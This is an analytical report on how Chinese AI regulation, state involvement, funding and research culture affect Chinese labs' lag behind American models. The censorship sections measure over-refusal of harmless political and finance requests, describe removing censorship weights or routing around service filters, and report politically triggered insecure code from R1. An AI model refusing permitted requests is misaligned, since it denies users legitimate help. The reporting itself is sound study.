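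In 2020, the government began a crackdown on China's technology companies. It stopped the payments firm Ant Group from listing its shares, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after its American listing. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, also became the main authority on AI and issued rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Many provisions, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy", were too vague to enforce, but the rules created a register of algorithms that the CAC later adapted for chatbots.

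Angela Huyue Zhang, a scholar of Chinese technology law, says the crackdown unnerved investors and discouraged new consumer technology companies, according to a summary of her work from the University of Cologne. This could help explain why Chinese firms were late to build chatbots. Nobody has measured the effect, though, and it would be hard to separate from that of the American chip restrictions of October 2022. According to Carnegie, many party leaders had also misjudged the technology, believing that China had largely caught up in AI because it led in computer vision.

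The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended that confidence, at a time when China's economy was also weak. The CAC's draft rules of April 2023 still required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, which no developer could have guaranteed. Chinese scholars published objections, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version, issued in July, was much softer. The government's economic planning agency signed it directly after the CAC, which indicated the planning agency's growing influence. Beijing also postponed a general AI law.

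The period since DeepSeek's early 2025 success is harder to classify, because the government has regained its confidence in technology while the economy remains weak. Carnegie cites reports that provincial officials screen DeepSeek's prospective investors and have told headhunters to leave its staff alone, and that some employees have handed in their passports. These measures limit whom a lab can deal with but do not directly restrict its research.

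### How a chatbot reaches the Chinese public

A Chinese start-up that wants to offer a model it has trained as an app in China must follow the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, and a technical document called the Basic Security Requirements. Qi's *AI in Chains* describes the measures and a draft of the requirements.

The start-up first samples each source of its training data. If more than 5% of a source's material is illegal or harmful, it excludes the whole source, including the acceptable material. The company must also train and certify the workers who label its data.

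Next it tests the model. Under the final requirements of February 2024, the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions. It must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set it should answer. With 300 questions in each set, it may wrongly answer up to 15 and wrongly refuse up to 15. The limit on wrong refusals prevents a developer from passing with a model that avoids every question about China.

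The written rules require at least 2,000 test questions and 500 questions that the model should refuse, but regulators have apparently asked for far more. *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances*, reported in July 2024 that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would refuse. About half of the questions to be refused concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

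The start-up then submits its assessment to the local office of the CAC and waits for registration. This requirement applies only to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, but Qi expects regulators to apply it to nearly every public chatbot. A company that builds an app on somebody else's registered model has an easier process and registers only with the local authorities.

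After approval, an app must put two kinds of label on what it generates, one plain to the user and the other in the file's data. Sabio (2025) translates these rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, in *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated or Composed Content*. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that the CAC has since penalised the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking labelling rules. An app's company must also report users who use the service illegally and repeat its security assessment after major updates.

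Much of a laboratory's work falls outside this process. The Interim Measures cover services for the public in mainland China, and Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. DeepSeek can therefore pre-train a model, run experiments and let its engineers use the result without registering anything. Industrial systems are also largely free of the content rules. In the South China Morning Post's *Risk of censorship to China's AI leadership ambitions is overblown*, Marianne Lu, then a student at Stanford, gave the example of a Huawei model that monitors mining equipment for faults.

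### What 2026 added

In April 2026, the CAC began a four-month campaign against misuse of AI. By July, it had removed more than 3,500 apps, agents and other products, according to *Why AI 'girlfriends', virtual companions may no longer be accessible in China* in The Indian Express.

China's new rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July. They cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" but not customer service, work assistance, education or scientific research, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Providers must remind users to take a break after two hours and step in when a user is in severe distress. They may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

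ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao shut down the features that let users design their own characters, although Doubao directed its users to a separate companion app. The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* reports that the rules also forbid training on sensitive user conversations. That removes some post-training data, but probably little that would help a model write code or solve mathematical problems.

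A proposal of 16 October could affect frontier laboratories more directly. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), two ministries want to require export licences for the weights, source code and training methods of the most advanced models. The requirement would cover a model if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, it had at least 2 trillion weights, or it ranked in the world's top ten on any of several measures. ChinaTalk puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. But Kimi K3 and three models from Baidu and Alibaba already exceed the size threshold, and so would Z.ai's GLM-5.5.

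Technology that is already public would be exempt, which gives laboratories a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. Exporters had to start registering immediately, and ChinaTalk thinks the registration form's questions about exports without a contract may refer to open releases. Moonshot still published the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November. If licences ended open releases, Chinese laboratories would also lose access to one another's results, which have so far spared them many experiments.

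Alongside the restrictions, the National Data Administration published draft rules on 26 November that were meant to make more data available for AI, according to a note from the firm Kangxin.

### Delay before release

A review delays a release only if the model is ready before the approval arrives. To measure the delay, a researcher would need to know when the developer finished the model, applied for approval and received it from the CAC. The CAC publishes lists of approved services but not waiting times.

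Baidu presented Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, five and a half months later. Regulation accounts for at most that much delay, because Baidu was also improving the product and the final rules did not exist until July. In 2024, an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* that his firm had failed its first review and that the whole process took months.

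Approvals have become much more frequent since then. Carnegie counts 64 registered services in 2023 and 238 (about 20 a month) in 2024. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) reports a total of 1,245 by the end of October 2026, including 133 added in September and October (about 67 a month).

Companies may be waiting as long as before even though approvals have risen, since the number of applicants may have grown just as quickly. When the length of the queue is steady, the average wait in months equals the number of services waiting divided by the number approved each month. At the recent approval rate, the wait would be three months if 200 services were waiting and about three weeks if 50 were. The CAC does not publish the length of the queue.

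Even a three-month review would not delay a laboratory's next model by three months, because its researchers can keep working in the meantime. The company would lose revenue and feedback from users. In the best-known case, DeepSeek offered R1 in its app on the day it released the weights, so there was no visible gap between the two, though it might have held both back until it was confident of the regulator's reaction.

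Axios argued that building political guardrails uses up computing resources and development time. The required tests take very little compute. A model with 100 billion active weights would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations to answer 70,000 questions at 1,000 tokens each, less than one six-hundred-thousandth of the compute for the training run in the first section. Staff time is a larger expense. Yu notes in *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* that DeepSeek had twenty people writing safety tests in early 2024. Their work covered many subjects besides politics, and American laboratories also employ people to write safety tests.

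### Narrower training data

The economist Stephen Roach made the strongest prediction about data. In *How censorship in China could hold back its quest for AI supremacy* (South China Morning Post, 2023), he argued that censorship would leave China with "small language models" because language models need a large body of text. He cited the research group Freedom House, which had given China 2 points out of 35 for freedom of online content.

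The direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the sources that the rules exclude and one without. No Chinese developer has published such an experiment, but excluding those sources probably does little harm, because by Qian's figure only about 1.1% of the web is in Chinese. Even if censorship had removed a fifth of the Chinese text that would otherwise be online, the whole web would be only about 0.3% smaller. The harm would be greater for subjects that people discuss mainly in Chinese, such as local history.

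Chinese models also contain much information that censorship keeps out of their answers. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reviews attempts to remove the censorship from DeepSeek-R1. Some researchers trained the model further on uncensored answers, which might have added the missing facts. Others located and removed the weights most associated with censorship. The edited models reportedly answered the sensitive questions and kept most of their benchmark performance. Since removing weights adds no information, the facts must have been in the original training data.

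*R1dacted* (2025) offers further evidence that developers add most of the censorship after pre-training. It tested DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model, on 10,030 questions to which R1 had given censored answers. V3 censored only 13.4% of them, mostly with stock praise of China instead of a refusal. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers chose only questions that R1 had censored, but that choice alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

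### Damage to the model's abilities

Post-training that teaches a model to avoid politics could make it worse at other things. Researchers have looked for this effect by comparing the same model with and without filters, testing downloaded weights, and adding political words to ordinary tasks.

In early 2024, Yu asked Alibaba's Qianwen, DeepSeek and Baichuan political questions on their regulated Chinese platforms and on Hugging Face, where the keyword filters did not apply. On Hugging Face, Qianwen defended the right to mock national leaders, while the version on Alibaba's platform denied that free speech was a universal value. When asked about the rule of law, the platform version produced nonsense, including the phrase "the rule of Frosty". On subjects that did not trigger censorship, the better Chinese models came close to ChatGPT. Yu's sample was small, and the two versions of each chatbot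 may have differed in more than their filters.

Later tests separate the effects of filters from those of the models more clearly. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found that Kimi K2.6 refused 20 finance questions as "high risk" on Moonshot's own service but answered all 20 through an intermediary. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), Moonshot's service blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China before Kimi K3 could answer. K3 wrote political statements 64 percentage points less often for claims critical of China than for harmless ones. The blocked prompts account for at most 27.5 of those points, so most of the drop must come from the model or from less visible filtering.

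CAISI tested censorship on downloaded weights, so no outside filter affected the results. It measured how often a model's answers agreed with the Communist Party's talking points. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with 5% of misleading talking points in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI later used a larger set of questions and found that Kimi K2 Thinking's agreement rate was 7% in English and about 26% in Chinese. The two sets of scores are not comparable, but DeepSeek and Kimi were both more censored in Chinese.

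American models also sometimes avoid politics. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 refused harmless political requests, and that the country involved made no difference. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) isolated the effect of the country better by giving ten models identical requests set in China, another country or a fictional one. Chinese models refused much more often when the setting was China. They were especially likely to refuse requests that would help people organise, even in support of the government.

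None of this shows that the models have become worse at ordinary work, and CAISI's own results suggest they have not. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 was the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, yet it scored higher than the original R1 on seven of eight benchmarks of coding, hacking, science, mathematics and general knowledge. The update included other training, so censorship might have lowered its scores by a few points, but it did not prevent large improvements.

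The best evidence of damage comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike ran R1 from its downloaded weights on 50 coding tasks, adding irrelevant details about the customer to the instructions. It tested 121 combinations of details, sent each prompt five times, and had another AI model grade the code. When the prompts contained no political words, R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompts said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

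That is an increase of about 8 percentage points. If both rates rest on 250 answers, the margin of error is roughly 7 points, so the true increase could be small. With so many combinations, a few would also show an increase of this size by chance. But CrowdStrike found significantly worse code for Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong, and chance is unlikely to explain that pattern. A person checked the grading model in only 85 cases and found it right in 91% of them.

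CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training gave the model negative associations with certain names, which affected unrelated work. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a complete solution in its reasoning trace.

In other cases the model hardly reasons at all. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that a smaller model distilled from R1 stopped reasoning immediately in almost every refusal. But when the researchers forced the reasoning to stop, the model refused only 3 of 100 questions, so the missing reasoning is mostly a result of the refusal rather than its cause. It can still make an answer worse if a long request includes one sensitive question.

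Such damage hardly affects how useful these models are, because few tasks contain the triggers. If one coding request in a thousand mentioned Tibet, and the flaw rate for those requests rose by 8 percentage points, the average flaw rate would rise by less than 0.01 percentage points. In the finance study, eight Chinese models refused 18 of 23,736 questions, or 0.08%. Fifteen of these refusals came from three DeepSeek models that would not discuss the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. These refusals would matter to an analyst who covers Moutai, but they would not change the lag between Chinese and American models.

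Models that other developers train on a Chinese model's answers may not inherit its censorship. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the American start-up CTGT distilled DeepSeek V4 Flash into a model that answered questions about Uyghur detention camps frankly. However, CTGT tested only one pair of models and sells distilled models itself. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models distilled from R1 did inherit its censorship. Both results are possible if the outcome depends on how many political answers the training examples contain.

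### The predictions of 2023 and 2024

Roach, Qi and Axios expected censorship to restrict training data, burden developers and make chatbots less useful. When Axios published its article, Chinese models had only recently passed GPT-4, but their lag behind the frontier then fell to four to eight months.

The prediction about data failed most clearly, because developers could train on foreign text and suppress unwanted answers afterwards. Qi's fear that users would turn away from Chinese chatbots also proved wrong. More than 700 million people in China used generative AI by June 2026, according to ABC Color, but they had few alternatives to Chinese chatbots because the main American ones do not officially serve China.

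Lu came closer to what happened when she argued that the rules constrained public chatbots but not the many other uses of AI. Employees of Chinese technology companies told her that the rules were not particularly onerous. Carnegie suggests that the government could relax because a chatbot's forbidden answer reaches one person, while a forbidden post on social media can reach millions.

Some of the original warnings may still be right. Chinese chatbots remain unreliable on Chinese politics, recent history and law, which limits their use for journalists, lawyers and historians. Small companies also have fewer people to prepare thousands of test questions. Qi cites an estimate that small firms and start-ups made up 44.2% of the companies that had filed algorithms. The lag could also have been shorter without the rules, because a delay of a few weeks would not be detectable in a measured lag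 that varies by several months.

### The burden on American and European developers

The rules in China, the European Union and California begin to apply at different points in a model's life.

| | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Providers of services to the mainland public | Providers of AI models and systems in the EU | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
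| Official approval before a chatbot's release | Yes, through registration | No | No |
| Political content | Must follow "core socialist values" | No comparable rule | No comparable rule |
| Main duties for frontier models | Content tests, filing and labels | Documentation, with risk assessment for the largest models | Published safety plans and incident reports |

A company launching a public chatbot therefore faces more official control in China than in Europe or the United States. The difference is smaller for a laboratory that only wants to train a better model. The EU's duties for the largest models apply to the model itself, while China's Interim Measures generally do not apply until a model is offered to the public. Mills reports that the EU's transparency duties took effect in August 2026, but that the EU postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

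American and Chinese rules on companion chatbots have some similarities. California has required providers to block conversations about suicide and self-harm since January 2026, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*.

Zhang describes the Chinese approach as strict control of information combined with rules that favour industry. She points out that the government has less incentive to regulate AI companies harshly because it invests in them and buys from them. American export controls weaken that incentive further, since the government doesn't want to add to the companies' burden. American developers face lawsuits over the text they train on, which she thinks could give Chinese companies a short-term advantage. These lawsuits can be expensive, as Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors shows.

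Zhang's view fits the softened rules of 2023 and the faster registrations since, but she formed it before the restrictions of 2025 and 2026. It is now more accurate about DeepSeek's freedom to train models than about ByteDance's freedom to offer AI companions. She also warns that lenient rules could let dangers build up and that the government could notice them too late.

A developer can lose time without an official review, as Anthropic says it did when it tightened its security. No published evidence shows that China's content rules have delayed the training of a frontier model.

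## State direction, finance and research culture

The Chinese government restrains companies with content rules when they release a product, but it can also push them forward by setting goals, paying for research or telling laboratories which chips to use. Foreign accounts often describe Chinese AI as a national project that the state runs this way. Others credit or blame Chinese research culture. Both explanations are easy to fit to events afterwards, so each needs to be tested against evidence that could disprove it.

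### Who builds the models

In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 entries in the government's public register of AI services, up to November 2025, and found that private companies had led in both building and launching models since 2023. State-owned companies, universities and government bodies played a smaller part and mostly built specialised tools, such as Tongji University's CivilGPT for civil engineers. China Telecom and China Mobile, the two big state telephone companies, had eight models between them.

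An earlier count, Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, linked 834 of 3,739 registered tools (22%) to the state in April 2025. Its broad definition of state affiliation covered any company in which a state investment fund held shares. DeepSeek would now meet that definition, because a state fund bought into it in June 2026.

Neither count is a good guide to the frontier. Alibaba had 66 entries in Trivium's data and DeepSeek had three, and new versions of a model rarely get their own entry. The lists cover only AI offered to the public, so they omit military and internal research and could miss a secret government laboratory. Still, none of the seven developers behind China's best-known models is a state-owned enterprise.

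MERICS, a German institute that studies China, gives the opposing account in *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*. It describes a "whole-of-nation" approach, in which the state brings together companies, universities and its own laboratories to work on goals it has chosen. The main example is Peng Cheng Lab, which the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments set up in 2018 to pool researchers and computing power. Huawei used the lab's machines in developing its PanGu language models. In July 2023, the government also chose six companies to write national standards for language models under the leadership of the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab.

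These programmes exist, but PanGu is not one of the models that determine China's measured lag. MERICS also quotes Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist and government adviser, complaining that a "battle of a hundred models" had spread computing resources too thinly. He wanted the state to form teams like those that had built China's nuclear weapons and first satellite. He would have had little reason to ask for this if the state had already been directing the work.

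### What the state supplies

Since 2021, the government's planning agency has been linking data centres across China into a national computing network. Many are in western provinces, where land and electricity are cheaper. The director of Peng Cheng Lab expects customers to buy computing power from the network as they buy electricity, without caring where it comes from. This may suit small jobs but not frontier training, which needs closely connected chips. By March 2023, more than 30 cities were building or planning their own AI computing centres, and a senior official warned them against "blind and disorderly" construction.

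Local governments also pay companies to develop and register models. According to Qian, Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, and other cities offer vouchers for computing time. Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan ($7.1 million) for base models trained on more than 10 billion tokens.

The training run described in the first section, with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, would take about 3.8 million H100 hours at a third of the chip's rated speed. At $2 an hour, that would cost nearly $8 million. Hangzhou's grant would cover most of it and Xuhui's less than a tenth. But the run uses 15 trillion tokens, 1,500 times Hangzhou's threshold of 10 billion, so models far from the frontier can also qualify for that grant. Grants of this size can influence which city a young company chooses or help it survive a bad year. They hardly matter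 to DeepSeek, which raised over 2,000 times Hangzhou's grant in October 2026 alone.

The state has been a modest customer so far. Qian found five medical assistants from public hospitals and seven customer-service chatbots from state-controlled banks. That could change. Kong and Li (2026) report in *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* that the recommendations for the next five-year plan call for AI in every sector of the economy. More public contracts would bring laboratories revenue but might also draw their staff away from frontier research.

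### The pressure to train on Huawei's chips

The clearest case of state direction at a frontier laboratory appears to have delayed its work. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Chinese regulators encouraged it to replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's Ascend chips, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek tried to train its next reasoning model, R2, on Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference (running finished models). The newspaper's three sources said these problems were the main reason R2 missed its planned release in May, according to *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025). KrASIA's *DeepSeek delays R2 launch over chip woes* (2025)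 notes that slow data labelling also contributed.

Besides their poorer software, Ascend chips suffered from instability and slow connections between chips, according to analysts cited by SiliconANGLE (2025). Both faults do much more damage in training than in inference. A chip that breaks while serving customers interrupts only the requests it is handling. In training, all the chips must share their results before the next step, so one slow connection holds up the others, and one failure can send the whole run back to its last saved copy. If each chip fails once every three years on average, a cluster of 10,000 chips has about nine failures a day. If they fail three times as often, it has one every 53 minutes.

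DeepSeek's R2 model was delayed by at least three months, from May to mid-August 2025. The full delay is unclear because DeepSeek never released a model under that name. It improved its existing models instead and launched V4 in April 2026. China's lag may not have grown by as much, since Alibaba and other laboratories kept releasing models.

DeepSeek has since moved further towards domestic chips. It adapted V4 to run on Huawei's hardware, and Huawei said its chips did some of the training, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. Before the launch, an analyst quoted in Daily Sabah's *Industry awaits DeepSeek's new model seen as test of China's AI* warned that such a move would require "substantial re-engineering" and could slow development. Nobody has published how much of V4's development time the adaptation took.

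In June, the Shenzhen government announced that a cluster of 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-weight model, adjusting all of its weights, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). Shenzhen is Huawei's home city, so its government has an interest in the claim. Post-training an existing model is also a smaller test than pre-training a new one. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

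The harder test is due in 2027, when DeepSeek plans to train V5 on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the plan to unnamed industry sources in a Chinese newspaper. If V5 appears on schedule, the months lost in 2025 may look like time spent learning a skill DeepSeek needed anyway. If DeepSeek has to return to Nvidia again, state pressure will have set it back twice. American restrictions also give DeepSeek reasons to switch, so the plan for V5 is weaker evidence of state pressure than the 2025 attempt.

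Chinese policy may also have limited laboratories' access to foreign chips. The US government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026, but The Straits Times reports that disagreements in both countries over the terms held up shipments.

### Companies that want to leave

Beijing wants to keep technology and staff in China, which can conflict with a company's need for foreign money or chips. This happened with Manus over a possible sale to Meta, and with MiroMind over computing capacity abroad. Investors who cannot sell a start-up to an American buyer have to rely on a Chinese buyer or a stock-market listing, so they may pay less for new companies.

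State restrictions have probably done little harm to China's frontier models so far. Manus is not among the leading laboratories and built its agent on other companies' models. DeepSeek had no trouble finding domestic investors in 2026. A ban on working abroad would do more harm if it kept a laboratory such as Moonshot from using the overseas chips it trains on.

### Who pays

In 2017, China attracted 48% of the world's investment in AI companies, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). By 2024, Chinese money was spread over many developers with limited funds. Triolo and Schaefer (2024), in *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024*, counted about 50 companies building models. Seven start-ups, including Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, had become central to the field, backed mainly by venture capital and large technology companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. But investors doubted that they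 would earn much soon, and many developers struggled to raise money or get computing power.

Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, raising about $560 million and $620 million respectively, far less than American laboratories raise privately. A listing also exposes a company to sudden shifts in investor sentiment. Both companies' shares fell 9% when DeepSeek released V4.

DeepSeek avoided outside investors for its first three years. It began in 2023 as a side project of Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States restricted them. These had only about as much computing power as 3,000 H100s, but DeepSeek did not have to convince anyone that its research would make money. Liang told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been the problem, but the chip bans were.

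That changed in June 2026, when DeepSeek raised about $7.4 billion, including $3 billion from Liang, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. A second round followed in October. The table compares both rounds with American fundraising in the same year, using figures from Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* and, for the October round, *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (杨, 2026).

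| Company | Date | Amount raised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2026 | $122 billion |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $65 billion |
| DeepSeek, first round | June 2026 | $7.4 billion |
| DeepSeek, second round | October 2026 | $15.8 billion |

The two American rounds raised eight times as much as DeepSeek's two. Capital spending is similarly uneven. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years, while Amazon spent well over $100 billion in 2025 alone.

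Investors' willingness to fund DeepSeek does not seem to be its main limit. The company sought 50 billion yuan in its second funding round and raised twice that. Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026) attributes the increase to investor demand after a successful model release. 杨, relaying a report by The Information, cites the rising price of Nvidia's best chips and fears of an AI bubble. An analyst told Reuters that without access to the best American hardware, Chinese companies had no reason to match American computing budgets. Smaller laboratories may still be short of both money and chips.

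State money became much more important between the two rounds. The national AI fund put in about $150 million in June, or 2% of the total, though it had hoped to lead the round. In October, state investors supplied about 27%, or some 28.5 billion yuan. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* confirms from company records that China Mobile and China Telecom were among the investors.

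This does not give the state a controlling stake. The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady* gives a valuation of about 500 billion yuan before the new money, so 28.5 billion bought roughly 5% of the enlarged company. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* explains that most first-round investors had to join a partnership managed by Liang, where they have no votes and cannot sell for five years. Only the national fund invested directly and kept its votes. But shareholdings are a poor measure of official influence, since regulators pressed DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips in 2025, before any state investor had joined its funding rounds.

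### Four claims about culture

People who explain Chinese AI by culture usually mean one of the four claims below. Each becomes testable only when it rules something out.

| Claim | What should follow if it is true |
|---|---|
| Deference: junior researchers do not challenge senior ones | Important ideas come from senior staff, and juniors need permission to test their own |
| Imitation: laboratories wait for others to prove that a method works | No important method appears in China first, and foreign laboratories find nothing to adopt |
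| Short horizons: companies prefer quick revenue to research | A laboratory with a popular product moves money and staff from research to sales |
| Long hours: a working week of six 12-hour days speeds up progress | Among laboratories with similar chips, those with the longest hours improve fastest |

Long hours could also slow research by leaving researchers exhausted and without time to think. If so, the hardest-working laboratories should improve most slowly.

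### How DeepSeek works

DeepSeek's research culture is not very deferential. In the July 2024 interview, Liang said that latent attention, the method that reduced the memory needed for long texts, began as a young researcher's idea, and that DeepSeek then formed a team that spent months making it work. He said employees could use the company's chips to test ideas without approval, and managers added resources once an idea looked promising. Liang was describing his own company, but former employees gave Reuters a similar account of its flat management in February 2025. Such freedom is easier to keep in a small company, and DeepSeek has grown since.

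Its hiring fits the same approach. Liang said he chose mainly recent graduates and doctoral students close to finishing, and valued ability and curiosity above experience. In a 2023 interview he said that experienced people tend to say at once how a job should be done, while newcomers have to work out what suits the current situation. Hiring this way could also be a cheap way to staff a laboratory that cannot match American salaries, but it would make little sense if the company expected juniors to defer to their seniors.

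Liang agreed with many of China's critics that the real gap with the United States was between originality and imitation, and he thought China could not remain a follower forever. DeepSeek's record contradicts the claim that Chinese labs only imitate. Latent attention was new when DeepSeek published it, and Meta has used DeepSeek's method of reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek did follow OpenAI in long reasoning, which it entered only after OpenAI had shown that it worked.

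DeepSeek has also resisted short-term goals more than the third claim allows. It continued to give away its weights after becoming famous in January 2025. In May 2026, Liang repeatedly told prospective investors that he was still pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). But commercial pressure is growing. Mint reports that some investors want more paid products and that DeepSeek is expanding its teams for commercial agents. DeepSeek has also hired a bank to prepare for a possible listing in Shanghai.

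The claim describes most other Chinese AI companies better. Qian finds that the founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot describe general intelligence as a long-term aim, but most leading Chinese developers focus on commercial uses such as online shopping, entertainment and office software. A generalisation that holds for Chinese companies on average can still mislead readers about the few laboratories that determine the lag.

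Former DeepSeek employees told Reuters about eight-hour days, which were unusual in Chinese technology companies. DeepSeek's success is evidence against the idea that long hours are necessary. A proper test would need reliable records of working time from several laboratories, and none has published them.

DeepSeek does not refute cultural explanations in general. It attracted attention because it succeeded, and one exceptional company is weak evidence about the average. A critic can also argue that it succeeded because it avoided the usual habits of Chinese companies, which would mean those habits harm other companies. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, seems to hold a similar view, since he said Chinese innovation lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people.

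### The best case for the sceptics

Guo and Xu (2026) argue in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* that the obstacle is China's institutions. The Communist Party controls the courts, banks and universities and can command private firms. It can therefore concentrate resources on a goal and produce isolated successes, as the Soviet Union did with Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. But an industrial revolution needs a long series of disruptive inventions. Guo and Xu think these depend on independent courts, investors who take risks, open debate, and customers with money to spend. They also think weak household demand gives Chinese companies less reason to automate and less revenue for research.

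They add that Chinese researchers are prominent in American teams, yet rarely, if ever, win major international AI awards for breakthroughs made at Chinese institutions. Likewise, the field's biggest changes came first from American companies. If the same researchers do their most original work abroad, the difference must come from where they work.

Part of this argument is about the wider economy, and China could fail to gain much from AI while its laboratories are only six months behind. The claim that industrial revolutions happen only in advanced democracies rests on very few cases, and imperial Germany was a leader in chemicals and electrical engineering without being a full democracy. Awards also come long after the work they recognise. The 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, went to three pioneers of deep learning partly for work from the 1980s. Researchers at Chinese companies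 have won more recent prizes. DeepSeek's paper on sparse attention won a best-paper award at a leading language conference in 2025, and a team led by an Alibaba researcher won one at NeurIPS.

The objection that China has produced no field-changing inventions is harder to answer, but there have been very few such inventions to count. Suppose there were five between 2012 and 2022, and that China's chance of producing each was 11%, its share of NeurIPS authors in 2019. The probability that it would produce none of them is 56% (0.89⁵). If its chance has since risen to 30%, the probability that it would produce neither of two later ones is 49%. China's lack of one so far is therefore unsurprising. At the same 30%, the probability that the next five would all come from elsewhere is only 17%, so if that happened, the sceptics would have a much better case. Even then, a shortage of chips for risky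 experiments could be the reason.

### Explanations that fit every outcome

A cultural account gains support from an event only if the event was more likely under that account than without it. Suppose someone puts a 40% probability on the claim that deference keeps Chinese laboratories away from the frontier. If the claim is true, a laboratory with a mostly Chinese-trained staff has a 10% chance of coming within a few months of the best American models. If it is false, the chance is 40%. After R1, the probability of the claim should fall to 14%:

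0.4 × 0.1 / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.14.

If deference explains both why Chinese laboratories fail to invent and why DeepSeek succeeded, it can't be used to forecast whether V5 will be good. A defender of the claim might say that obedience helped DeepSeek because disciplined staff are good at efficient engineering. But R1 would then be just as likely whether the claim was true or false, so the claim's probability would stay at 40%.

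Comparisons that hold national culture roughly constant are more useful. Chinese laboratories differ in size, hierarchy and ownership, so if a flat organisation helps, the flatter ones should produce more new methods from the same number of chips. Another comparison is to follow researchers who studied in China and then moved to American laboratories. If their upbringing made them deferential, they should propose fewer ideas there too, whereas a difference that disappears when they change employers points to management.

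DeepSeek has taken money from nearly 30 new and existing investors, is building commercial teams and may go public. These changes may soon test whether its way of working explains its originality. If it does, DeepSeek should publish fewer new methods relative to its size and chips as it becomes more like other companies.
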